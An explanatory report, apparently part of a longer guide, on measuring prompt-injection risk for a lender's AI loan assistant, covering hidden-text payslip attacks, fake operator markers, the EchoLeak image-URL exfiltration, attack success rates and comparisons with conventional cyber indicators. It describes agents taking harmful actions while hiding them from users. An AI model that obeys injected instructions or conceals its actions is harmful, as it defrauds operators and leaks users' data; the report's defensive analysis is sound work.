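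In direct injection, the attacker types hostile text to the model. For example, one of the lender's employees might try to persuade the assistant to show a file the employee has no right to see. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in something the model will read later, such as an email, a web page or a payslip, and the person using the system may never notice it. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* credits Kai Greshake and his collaborators with naming indirect injection. The lender should worry more about indirect injection, because applicants supply documents but never talk to the assistant.

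In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into producing something its maker forbids. He writes that developers who confuse the two often ignore prompt injection because they think it can only embarrass the model's vendor.

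The attack works because software joins the lender's instructions and the document's text into one sequence of tokens before each run, and the model calculates its response from the whole sequence. Developers put markers around the operator's instructions and train the model to give those instructions priority. The model strongly tends to do so, but no software enforces it. Attackers can also imitate the markers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a public competition to attack agents for prizes, lists fake operator instructions among the most common strategies. Variants of this strategy worked on every model and in every scenario in the competition.

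Training the model to ignore all instructions in documents would make it ignore legitimate ones too. The assistant should follow the lender's policy documents on how to treat overtime pay, but ignore a similar instruction in a payslip. Both arrive as text, so the model has to judge from context which one has authority.

### From upload to unauthorised action

Suppose the applicant with the hidden white text on the payslip earns $4,000 a month, and the text tells the assistant to record $8,000. (These figures, like all the lender's figures in this section, are invented.)

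| Step | What happens | What the lender can log |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | The applicant submits the file | Account, time and a checksum of the file |
| Extraction | Software pulls out all the text, including the white text | The extracted text, and any words missing from an image of the page |
| Screening | A detector scores the text for hidden instructions | Score, threshold and detector version |
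| Reading | The model receives the lender's instructions and the payslip together | The full input, the source of each part and the model version |
| Request | The model asks to write $8,000 to the application record | The action and its values |
| Check | Software allows the request, blocks it or sends it to a person | The decision, and who or what made it |
| Action | The income in the record changes | Old and new values, with a link to the payslip |
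| Report | The assistant tells staff that it has processed the payslip | The message |

The log entry at extraction is useful because it doesn't depend on the attacker's wording. Software can compare the text in the file with the text visible on the page and flag any difference. Many harmless scans also contain an invisible layer of searchable text, but it normally matches the visible text.

A request to record a false income is harder to recognise as an attack, because the assistant writes thousands of incomes a month and one more looks normal. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose harmful actions of this kind for a later competition. In one scenario, the attacker had to make an email assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read. A rule that flags only unusual types of action would miss both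 this and the false income, so the lender needs to check the income figure itself, for example against a credit bureau's.

The assistant's final message is the least reliable evidence of prompt injection. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Participants carried out 8,648 successful attacks. An indicator based on the assistant's account of its own work would therefore miss many of the attacks that matter most.

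### How exposed an agent is

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simple test of exposure. An agent is in danger if it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could control, and can communicate externally. The attacker can then use that content to instruct the agent to find the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this attack.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's test. It allows an agent to have at most two of three abilities in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should not operate without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

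Meta's version of the third property is broader because it also covers changing something, such as a record. If the lender took away the assistant's power to send emails, the assistant could no longer easily leak data, so it would pass Willison's test. It would still fail Meta's, because it could write a false income to an application record. Since false incomes are the lender's main concern, the lender should use Meta's definition.

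The first exposure indicator is the share of runs that combine all three properties. The lender should count what the assistant could do in each run, even if it didn't do it. Suppose the assistant reads 10,000 documents a month, one per run, and sends an email in 400 of those runs. Counting only those 400 would understate the lender's exposure to leaks at 4% of runs, because the assistant was able to send an email in all 10,000 and a hostile document could have made it do so in any of them.

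A run should also include everything still in the model's context. If the assistant keeps notes from one document to the next, a hostile instruction could reach it in one run and take effect in a later one. For this reason, Meta's rule applies per session, and a new session starts with an empty context.

The second exposure indicator is the number of actions the assistant takes without human approval. If it takes 20,000 actions a month and staff approve 2,000 of them, the indicator is 18,000. The lender should count income changes separately from reminders about missing documents, because otherwise a drop in reminders could hide a rise in unapproved income changes.

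Approval reduces exposure only if people check what they approve. Meta warns that a user may blindly confirm a warning. The lender could test how well staff check by mixing 50 false requests into the real ones. If staff approve 20 of them, the approval step stops 60% of such requests, and the 2,000 approved actions are less safe than they appear.

Like other exposure indicators, these two do not estimate how many attacks will happen. Meta also cautions that its rule does not protect against less serious results of injection, such as false information in an agent's answer.

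### What an attack success rate means

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions:

attack success rate = successful attacks / attempted attacks

Both numbers depend on choices that testers make. *AgentDojo* (2024), an early test environment for agents, uses small programs to determine what counts as a success. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that these programs inspect the simulated system after the agent has finished, for example to check whether the agent transferred money. This avoids relying on another language model to judge the outcome.

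Dziemian and colleagues used similar programs but usually added a second condition, that the agent's reply had to hide the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model in their competition, took the harmful action in about 16% of cases and also met the second condition in about 53% of those, so its published attack success rate is 8.5%. A false income harms the lender whether or not the assistant hides the attack, so the 16% would be closer to the rate the lender needs.

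The choice of denominator can change the success rate even more. Participants made 271,588 attempts but asked for a judgement on only 67,634, after seeing how the agent had responded. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those judged.

An attack success rate also needs a description of the attacker. Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt can easily defeat defences with a reported attack success rate of 0% on fixed tests. Their own participants could see the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. An applicant knows less about the lender's assistant, but may learn something from whether the lender approves the loan.

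The success rate in a test also depends on which model the attacks first worked on. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on every model in their study. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded against the others 44% to 81% of the time. No attack that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, succeeded against Opus 4.5. The researchers have published 95 of the Qwen attacks, chosen because they did not work on any of the closed models. A lender that used this set to test a closed model from the study would probably get a success rate near zero and learn almost nothing about the model's robustness.

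Testers should also report which safeguards were on and how well the agent did its normal tasks with them, because an assistant can have an attack success rate of zero simply by refusing to read any document. *StepGuard* (2026), which uses a second model to check an agent's actions before they reach its tools, measures both attack success and success on normal tasks. Suppose a filter reduces the lender's attack success rate from 2% to 0.5%, but the share of genuine payslips that the assistant fails to process rises from 1% to 6%. At 10,000 documents a month, staff would have to read 500 more by hand. The lender needs both figures to decide whether the extra work is acceptable.

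### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each injection attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. Limiting uploads is therefore a useful safeguard. An applicant who can upload only three documents has about a 3% chance of success, but can get round the limit by opening several accounts.

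Real prompt injection attempts are rarely independent. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the attacker should have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios (67%), but it broke 13.

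The successes were even more concentrated in Anthropic's test of computer use, where the model works through a screen, mouse and keyboard. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate was 0.54% on average but about 7.5% in that scenario, so an average can hide a serious weakness in one part of an agent's work. Alongside the average, the lender should report the share of scenarios in which any attack succeeded and the success rate in the worst one.

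The formula can overstate a persistent attacker's chance of success. The news site VentureBeat reports that a single attack on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, success would be practically certain by the 200th, but the measured figure was 78.6%. With safeguards, it was 57.1%. The formula could also understate the chance of success if the attacker learns from each failure.

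Dependence between attempts changes the chance that none succeeds, but it does not affect the lender's earlier tolerance calculation, which uses only the expected number of successes.

A test in which every attack fails also leaves some uncertainty. If the true success rate is p, the probability that 300 independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. The lender can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below the 0.83% limit from its tolerance calculation, the lender would need about 360 failed attacks in a row.

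These calculations depend on how different the tests are from one another. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger collection of successful attacks may be the same attack repeated, and reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from the competition data, but 63 of the successful attacks they analysed were still minor variations on one participant's template, which presented the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel. The template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

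If the lender's 300 attacks were ten wordings of each of 30 ideas, and the wording made no difference, the lender would in effect have run only 30 tests, and the upper limit would be about 10%.

The same caution applies to the best results in Anthropic's card. In a test of Opus 5 as a browser agent with the strongest safeguards, the attacker made ten attempts in each of 129 environments, and none succeeded. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.23%. If the ten attempts in an environment always succeeded or failed together, the limit would be about 2.3%. Either limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

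### Published success rates

*AgentDojo* contained 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases, set in simulated offices, banks, travel services and chat systems. Its attacks were relatively simple, as the paper acknowledges. It is now more useful for testing newer attacks on a common set of tasks than for showing that an agent is safe.

In the much larger 2025 competition, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models over a month, and more than 60,000 succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an average success rate of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. The organisers then tested models with a selection of the best attacks. One query caused a violation in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten queries raised the rate to nearly 100% for most models.

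In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, attack success rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The rules, scenarios and models had changed over the previous year, and an attack usually had to be hidden to count as a success, so the results do not show that agents became several times safer.

More recent figures come from developers. Anthropic's card gives these results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning:

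| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The attacker in the coding test had trained on earlier models, so the low rate may partly reflect attacks better suited to those models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes, but also reports that the newer model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

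Gray Swan, the security company that ran both competitions, also publishes its own ratings. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, the probability of compromise across 15 indirect attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If this is the chance that at least one of 15 independent attacks succeeds, 94.3% corresponds to about 17% per attack. Gray Swan pays for these public assessments itself and controls the conclusions, but it is not entirely independent of the companies it rates, since it makes the attack tool that Anthropic used for its coding and computer-use tests.

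It is tempting to put all these numbers in one league table. The results for a single older model, Claude Opus 4.5, show why that would be a mistake:

| Test of Opus 4.5 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Public competition, per attempt | 0.5% |
| Replay of attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark of strong attacks, 1 attempt | 4.7% |
| The same benchmark, 10 attempts | 33.6% |
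| The same benchmark, 100 attempts | 63% |
| Anthropic's browser test, model alone | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's browser test, with improved safeguards | 1.4% |

The benchmark figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the browser figures come from Anthropic. In the browser test, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment, but Anthropic counted only attacks that the model encountered. The highest figure is more than 100 times the lowest for the same model.

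Even within one developer's range, how models compare depends on the setting. Without safeguards, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in the browser (0.93% versus 3.70%) but worse in computer use (2.25% versus 0.54%). Claude Mythos 5 had a rate of 0.45% in coding and 29.7% in the browser.

Developers also report results that differ in scope and metric. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on the model's connections to other services. OpenAI reported a robustness score, for which higher is better, unlike an attack success rate.

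The fairest comparisons use the same attacks and the same number of attempts for every model. In one such benchmark in Anthropic's card, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable, because people developed the attacks in a competition that included that model, which makes the attacks more likely to succeed against it. The lender would learn more from testing its own assistant with its own documents than from any of these rankings.

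### Signals from daily use

Test results cover only the attacks that testers chose to run, so the lender also needs signals from real documents to see what applicants are doing. The most plentiful signals are flags from a detector, which is a set of rules or a model that scores text for signs of injection. Microsoft offers a detector called Prompt Shields, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as integrated with its Defender for Cloud security service.

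A flag is weak evidence by itself. When researchers at Google searched the web for typical injection phrases, most matches were harmless, including research papers and security articles about prompt injection. The researchers had to use a language model to judge the intent of the matches, then pass them to people. The lender could have the same problem if an applicant who works in computer security uploads a letter describing the job. As with poisoned data, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false flags than real ones when attacks are rare.

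A rise in flags has at least three possible explanations. Suppose the lender screens 120,000 documents a year, of which 120 are hostile. Its detector catches half of those and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, which makes 60 correct flags and 60 false ones. The next year, the total goes from 120 to 180:

| Explanation | Hostile documents | Share caught | False-positive rate | Flags | Share of flags that are correct |
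|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year before | 120 | 50% | 0.05% | 120 | 50% |
| More attacks | 240 | 50% | 0.05% | 180 | 67% |
| Better detector | 120 | 100% | 0.05% | 180 | 67% |
| More false positives | 120 | 50% | 0.10% | 180 | 33% |

A rise in a lender's yearly flags from about 120 to about 180 could come from more attacks, a better detector or more false positives. More attacks mean a higher risk, a better detector means a lower one, and more false positives mean only extra work. Reviewing the flagged documents would reveal an increase in false positives, because the share of correct flags would fall, but it would not distinguish more attacks from a better detector. For that, the lender can run the old version of the detector on the new year's documents. The old version will also produce about 180 flags if attacks have doubled, but about 120 if only the detector has improved. This test requires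 the lender to have kept the extracted text and recorded which version was in use.

Trends from outside the organisation have the same ambiguity. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google found a 32% relative increase in malicious injections on public web pages between November 2025 and February 2026. Google ran the same scan on different versions of a web archive, so a change of detector is a less likely explanation. But a relative increase doesn't show how common such pages are, and a page can contain an injection that no agent reads. Google and the security company Forcepoint, which did its own search, found no sophisticated coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint found hidden instructions for making payments.

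Blocked actions are usually stronger evidence than flags. If the rule against emailing anyone but the applicant stops a message, the assistant may already have followed a hostile instruction. Anthropic uses both methods in its browser products, where one safeguard inspects incoming material and another blocks dangerous actions. A blocked action that follows an unflagged document may also mean that the detector missed something, and the lender should add that document to its tests. Some blocks will have innocent causes, such as an applicant's new email address. The number of blocks can also fall because somebody has loosened the rule.

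The lender can detect leaks by creating false customer files, called markers, with names and account numbers that appear nowhere else, and searching outgoing messages for those details. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send this information, so false alarms should be rare. The method works best against large thefts. If the assistant could search 50,000 customer files and 100 were markers, an attack that copied 1,000 files at random would include at least one marker about 87% of the time, compared with 0.2% for an attack that copied one file. Markers would not detect a false income, because no data leaves the lender.

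The outcome indicator is a confirmed incident, which requires ruling out ordinary errors. For example, an assistant that records an income of $8,000 from a $4,000 payslip may have simply misread it. To check, staff can run the document several times with the hidden text and several times without it. If the assistant doubles the income only when the text is present, the injection is the likely cause. Staff need to use the model version from the original run, since a later one might resist the attack.

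### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

*EchoLeak* (2025) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. The attacker, who needed no account at the company, sent the employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot for sensitive information, Copilot's answer included an image whose web address contained that information. The employee's browser tried to load the image, and the request carried the information to the attacker. The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Collard, in *Beware the poisoned prompt*, identifies it as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

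The attack got past Microsoft's existing defences, which included a classifier to detect injections, a filter that removed some external links, and browser settings that restricted which sites Copilot's answers could load content from. A company that monitored only the number of injections flagged by the classifier could therefore have seen no change while data was leaving.

An exposure indicator could have given a warning beforehand, but only if it was based on a careful list of what Copilot could do. Copilot read emails from strangers and had access to private files. The data left through the display of an image, which many people would not think of as communicating with the outside world. A company that counted only obvious actions, such as sending emails, would have wrongly concluded that Copilot had just two of the three dangerous properties.

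The company might have detected the leak by searching for marker data in both its outgoing emails and the web addresses its browsers requested. Even then, the search could have missed a marker if the attacker had told Copilot to encode it.

Willison writes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by closing the route through which data could leave. This should lower the exposure indicator, but the model may follow hostile instructions as often as before.

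## How these indicators compare with conventional cyber risk indicators

Conventional cyber indicators can miss attacks, just as Microsoft's injection detector missed EchoLeak. But they use familiar units, such as days without a patch or failed logins per hour, and security teams already have tools to collect them.

### Five conventional indicators

Typical cyber indicators cover unpatched systems, failed logins, the time a team takes to detect and respond to an intrusion, employees' mistakes in phishing tests, and outages. All five are easy to explain to a board but can also mislead it.

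NIST's patching example starts its 14-day clock when a team discovers a flaw, so the result depends on how often the team looks. Suppose two companies install every patch nine days after discovery, but one scans its systems daily and the other every 30 days. If flaws appear at random times, systems stay exposed for about 9.5 days on average at the company that scans daily and about 24 days at the other. Neither company would ever have a system in NIST's leading or lagging count. (These figures are invented, as are all the companies in this section.)

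Those counts also include only flaws with a CVSS severity score of 10. The score mainly rates how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage could follow. It doesn't predict whether anyone will try. The counts therefore include flaws that score 10 even if nobody uses them, and omit a flaw that scores 8 even if criminals already use it.

Quinn and colleagues give two more teaching examples, for logins and outages:

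| Element | Logins | Outages |
|---|---|---|
| Risk appetite | Only authorised people may access the systems, to protect health information | Keep disruptions to customer-facing websites to a minimum |
| Risk tolerance | At most 5 failed logins per user per hour, and 30 across all users | Outages of up to 2 hours for no more than 5% of customers |
| KPI | Failed logins in an hour | Hours of outage; percentage of customers affected |
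| Leading KRI | 4 failures for one user, or 25 across all users, within an hour | 1.5 hours for more than 5% of customers, or over 2 hours for fewer than 5% |
| Lagging KRI | 6 failures for one user, or 35 across all users, within an hour | Over 2 hours for more than 5% of customers |

The login example needs a limit across all users because an attacker can try one common password on each of 50 accounts. No user would have more than one failure, but the total would be 50. But a fixed limit doesn't suit every company. If 2,000 employees log in between 8 and 9 a.m. and 2% mistype their passwords, the company has 40 failures and exceeds the lagging threshold on an ordinary day.

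If few other people mistype their passwords, a patient attacker could stay below both early warnings by making three guesses an hour on each of eight accounts, which is 24 guesses an hour or 576 a day. An intruder with a stolen password may log in without a single failed attempt. The thresholds also leave a small gap, since 33 failures in an hour exceed the tolerance of 30 but don't reach the lagging threshold of 35.

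The outage example has a similar gap. An hour-long website outage that affects every customer triggers neither KRI, even if it happens daily. Under a strict reading, the tolerance would not allow such an outage, because it affects more than 5% of customers.

Average detection times are also misleading because a team can only time the intrusions it has found. Suppose a company finds nine intrusions, each two days after it began, so its mean time to detect is two days. It then buys better software, which finds a tenth intruder who has been inside for 200 days. The mean rises to 21.8 days, although the company has become better at detecting intruders.

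In a phishing test, an organisation sends its own employees fake phishing emails and counts how many respond. The failure rate, like an attack success rate, means little without a description of the attack, because it depends heavily on the email used. If 15% of employees click on a message that imitates the payroll department and 3% click on a crude one, a company that switches to the crude one can report an 80% fall in failures even though its employees are no more careful than before.

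### What NIST asks of a good measure

In the first volume of SP 800-55, its *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (December 2024), NIST lists seven characteristics of a good measure:

- **Accuracy:** the data reflect the security objective that the organisation wants to assess.
- **Numeric precision:** the data are naturally numerical.
- **Correctness:** the people who collect the data follow a set specification.
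- **Consistency:** the result doesn't depend on who does the measuring.
- **Time-based reference:** the measure refers to a fixed point in time.
- **Replicability:** repeating the measurement under identical conditions gives the same result.
- **Unit-based standardisation:** the data use standard units and formats.

A count of unpatched servers does well on most of these, since two people running the same scanner on the same day should get the same number. The population stability index (PSI) is just as repeatable once the lender fixes the bins and reference month. It is weaker on what NIST calls accuracy, because it measures how much the lender's applicants have changed, whereas the lender wants to avoid losses. An attack success rate is closer to the lender's objective but less consistent, because a more skilful tester will find more attacks that work.

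NIST also distinguishes measures from semi-quantitative results, whose numbers have no meaning outside their own scheme. The percentage of authorised accounts that belong to current employees, such as 98%, means the same thing anywhere, whereas "level 3" has meaning only within a particular maturity scale. By this standard, neither CORTEX's composite AI risk scores nor CVSS scores are arguably measures, even though NIST's patching example depends on a CVSS score.

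The guide warns against adopting a number just because it is available. Its example is an organisation that cares most about keeping a public website running and tracks the average number of port scans (automated checks for open connections) per day. The figure could be accurate but irrelevant to that goal. However, a rise in scanning can be a reasonable leading indicator for the agency that Quinn and colleagues describe, because its goal is to keep intruders out.

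### The two kinds of indicator side by side

| Question | Conventional cyber indicators | Indicators for the four AI failures |
|---|---|---|
| What do they count? | Mostly conditions and events, such as a missing patch or a failed login | Mostly rates, distances and gaps that someone estimates from samples |
| Does a fix close the exposure? | Often, for a known flaw | Sometimes for one route to harm, rarely for the whole failure |
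| When does the truth come out? | At once for an outage, perhaps months later for a hidden intruder | Within a day for a misread payslip, after a year for a loan, perhaps never for a poisoned record |
| Do thresholds have an agreed basis? | Units are common, but organisations mostly choose their own limits | A few conventions exist, often from other settings |
| Do results compare across organisations? | Roughly, if both use the same definitions | Rarely |
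| Who owns the data? | Mainly security and IT teams | Several teams, plus vendors and credit bureaus |
| What can a supplier hide? | Unannounced flaws and the condition of servers it runs | Those, plus training data, weights and changes to the model |

Some of the lender's indicators have a close counterpart in cybersecurity:

| Failure | The lender's indicator | Nearest cyber indicator | Main difference |
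|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | PSI of the month's scores | Departures from users' normal behaviour | Drift often has no culprit |
| Bias | Ratio of two groups' approval rates | Share of customers an outage affects | An outage is always a failure, but a refusal may be correct |
| Data poisoning | Training records without a verified origin | Systems without a patch | Verifying a record's origin doesn't make it true |
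| Prompt injection | Share of test attacks that succeed | Share of employees who fail a phishing test | Employees differ, but one model reads every document |

A low success rate for prompt injection tests is less reassuring than an equally low failure rate on a phishing test. If 5% of employees fail a phishing test, a criminal who sends the same email to one employee probably won't succeed. But if 5% of test attacks work on the lender's assistant, those attacks may work nearly every time, and an applicant who learns one of them can share it with others.

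Bias has the weakest counterpart among conventional cyber risk indicators, because security teams rarely need to know whether a control works equally well for different groups of people. The lender's security team probably has no data on applicants' race or sex.

### Testing the patching analogy

The lender cannot manage prompt injection as it manages software flaws, by counting the systems that have the weakness and setting a deadline to fix them. Despite the similar name, prompt injection lacks the kind of dependable fix that exists for SQL injection.

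SQL injection works because a website pastes what a visitor types, such as a name, straight into a database command. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the name separately. The database then treats whatever fills the blank as a name, even if it looks like a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argues against the comparison. He writes that a language model has no equivalent of the placeholder that keeps data separate from commands in a SQL query, and that neither training nor markers around the data can supply one. He thinks it very possible that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection as they have SQL injection.

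David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that has special permissions and is tricked into using them for someone who doesn't. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises security teams to treat the risk as one that will remain. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

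This is a serious problem for a patching-style indicator. A company can count the web forms that still paste visitors' text into commands, and fixing them can bring the count to zero. But the lender's assistant would stay on a list of systems exposed to prompt injection for as long as it read applicants' documents. Staff could not meet a 14-day deadline for fixing it, so they would either ignore the deadline or mark the weakness as fixed after installing a filter. David C warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection and against filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways.

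His argument is about how the models work, not how often attacks succeed. A model could remain confusable in principle and still resist nearly every attack an applicant is likely to try. That might be enough for the lender, whose tolerance is one expected success a year. But the lender would have to keep testing, because a low success rate against last year's attacks doesn't show that the weakness has gone.

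The patching analogy works better for the assistant's permissions. David C recommends limiting what the system can do with safeguards that don't depend on a language model. He cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. The lender could list every action the assistant can take while reading an applicant's document but the applicant could not take directly.

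Suppose the list has two items, setting an applicant's verified income and searching internal policy documents. The lender could make the assistant write to a separate "claimed income" field. Ordinary software would copy the figure to the verified field only if a credit bureau's figure was within 10% of it, and would send other cases to staff. That would cut the list to one item. The number of items on the list is much like a count of unpatched servers, because each item can have an owner, a deadline and a check that shows when the work is finished. It can also rise again if somebody gives the assistant a new tool.

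Patching is an imperfect model for conventional security too. A patch removes one flaw from one program, and researchers then find others. Even a fix for a whole class of flaws helps only if developers use it. According to David C, SQL injection dates from the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when few of the many websites that relied on SQL had dealt with the risk. Defaults improved only after a decade of breaches. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same pattern.

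Drift, bias and data poisoning each fit the patching analogy differently. Retraining a model can correct drift until conditions change again, so it is closer to maintenance than to a patch. A change that reduces bias by closing one gap between groups can widen another. Deleting a poisoned record and retraining the model removes that record's influence but leaves any undetected ones in place.

### Thresholds, comparisons and who holds the data

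The limits in NIST's examples are no better founded than many AI thresholds. Quinn and colleagues offer them as illustrations and don't derive 14 days or five failed logins from evidence about attacks. The PSI cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.25 and the four-fifths rule for selection rates are also conventions. Cyber thresholds do, however, have a direct meaning. A manager can judge whether two hours without a website is too long, but few could say whether a PSI of 0.12 is too high without seeing the effect on loans.

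Both kinds of indicator are difficult to compare across organisations. Patching times are comparable only if companies measure from the same event and count the same systems. Attack success rates are even harder to compare, because the rate for a single model differed more than a hundredfold depending on the test. Lenders that advertise to different people will get different approval ratios from the same model, so those ratios are not directly comparable either, even though they have no units.

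Both also depend on complete records. NIST's guide treats data from an incident database as suspect if only a few parts of the organisation report to it. A low number of confirmed prompt injections would be equally suspect if one of the lender's offices investigated false incomes and the others corrected them without investigating.

For each measure, NIST's guide recommends recording the formula, target, data source and collection frequency. It also recommends naming an information owner, a collector and a customer (the person who reviews the result). The owner and collector should, according to the guide, be different people where possible, though small organisations may find this difficult. For the attack success rate, the lender could name the team that runs the assistant as owner, internal audit as collector and the head of lending operations as customer.

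For most cyber indicators, the owner and the collector can both work in IT. The AI indicators require more cooperation because statisticians hold the scores, the lending department holds the repayment records, the compliance department may hold data on applicants' groups, and the vendor holds the model's weights. A security analyst may not have access to any of this, even if they can see every login to the lender's systems.

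Conventional security teams can't see everything their suppliers do either. A company that rents an online payroll service can't scan the supplier's servers for missing patches. But a company can usually check the version of software it runs itself, while the lender can't be certain which version of the language model it is renting.

### Severity scores for AI flaws

Severity scores are based on the assumption that a flaw belongs to a product and is about equally dangerous wherever the product runs. CVSS users can adjust scores for their own circumstances, but the danger of prompt injection depends on those circumstances far more than that of most flaws. David C equates its impact with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. Prompt injection might only embarrass a company that uses a model to answer questions on its website, but it could cause a bad loan if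 the lender used the same model. A single score for the model would therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

Specific attack paths are easier to score. EchoLeak has an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities because it used a particular route through a particular product. The lender could rate each route through its assistant by the tools it leads to, and repeat the rating whenever it adds a tool. Drift and bias involve no attacker and no flaw in the usual sense, so a scale based on how easily someone could exploit a weakness would not suit them.

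Common names for attacks on AI may come before a common score for their severity. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with a new index of attacks on agents, and invited comments until 18 December. It sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Shared names would help two lenders confirm that they were counting the same attack, but wouldn't show how severe it would be.

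### What carries over directly

Much of conventional security works for AI systems with little change, chiefly because the systems still consist of files, accounts and servers. The easiest place to start is an asset inventory, which for the lender should list models and their versions, training datasets, the assistant's instructions, its store of policy documents and the tools it can use. The number of items without a named owner is a useful indicator, because nobody is clearly responsible for investigating an alarm about those items.

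Access logs help against data poisoning because someone who falsifies repayment records in the lender's systems has to log in first. Suppose staff normally edit about 30 old repayment records a week, and one account edits 40 on a Sunday night. The log is enough to raise an alarm, even if nobody knows which edits are false. Access logs would not help against poisoned text that the vendor's model learned before the lender bought access. Checksums can protect the lender's policy documents in the same way that they protect downloaded training data.

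Failed requests to a system's tools are a useful equivalent of failed logins. David C expects attackers will usually need several tries to refine an attack, so these failures may reveal one at an early stage. The lender could set a limit for each applicant's account, as NIST does for each user, and have a person read the documents after two blocked requests in a week. An applicant who practised on a similar assistant elsewhere might succeed at the first attempt, without any failed requests to count.

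Response times carry over best because the lender can measure them without knowing the ground truth about any loan. The lender can run a drill in which someone raises a false alarm at an unannounced time, then measure how long staff take to stop the assistant from recording incomes. At 10,000 documents a month, the assistant reads about 14 an hour around the clock, so if staff take 36 hours to stop it, it will process about 500 more documents.

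Security teams also learn from near misses. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes how a US bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. On one of them, three of the four safety mechanisms failed. Counting failed safeguards would have shown how close that bomb came to exploding, which a count of accidental detonations would have missed. The lender could likewise count the safeguards that failed for each hostile document it finds. If the detector missed the hidden text and the assistant obeyed it, but the income check blocked the result, two of the three safeguards failed.

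### One alarm, three possible causes

Conventional security alarms are often ambiguous, but a shift in an AI system's data can have causes that security teams don't normally investigate. Suppose the share of the lender's applications in the safest score band rises from 20% to 26% in a week, and the other four bands shrink equally. With 2,500 applications that week and 10,000 in the reference month, the calibrated PSI statistic is about 41, far above its limit of 9.49.

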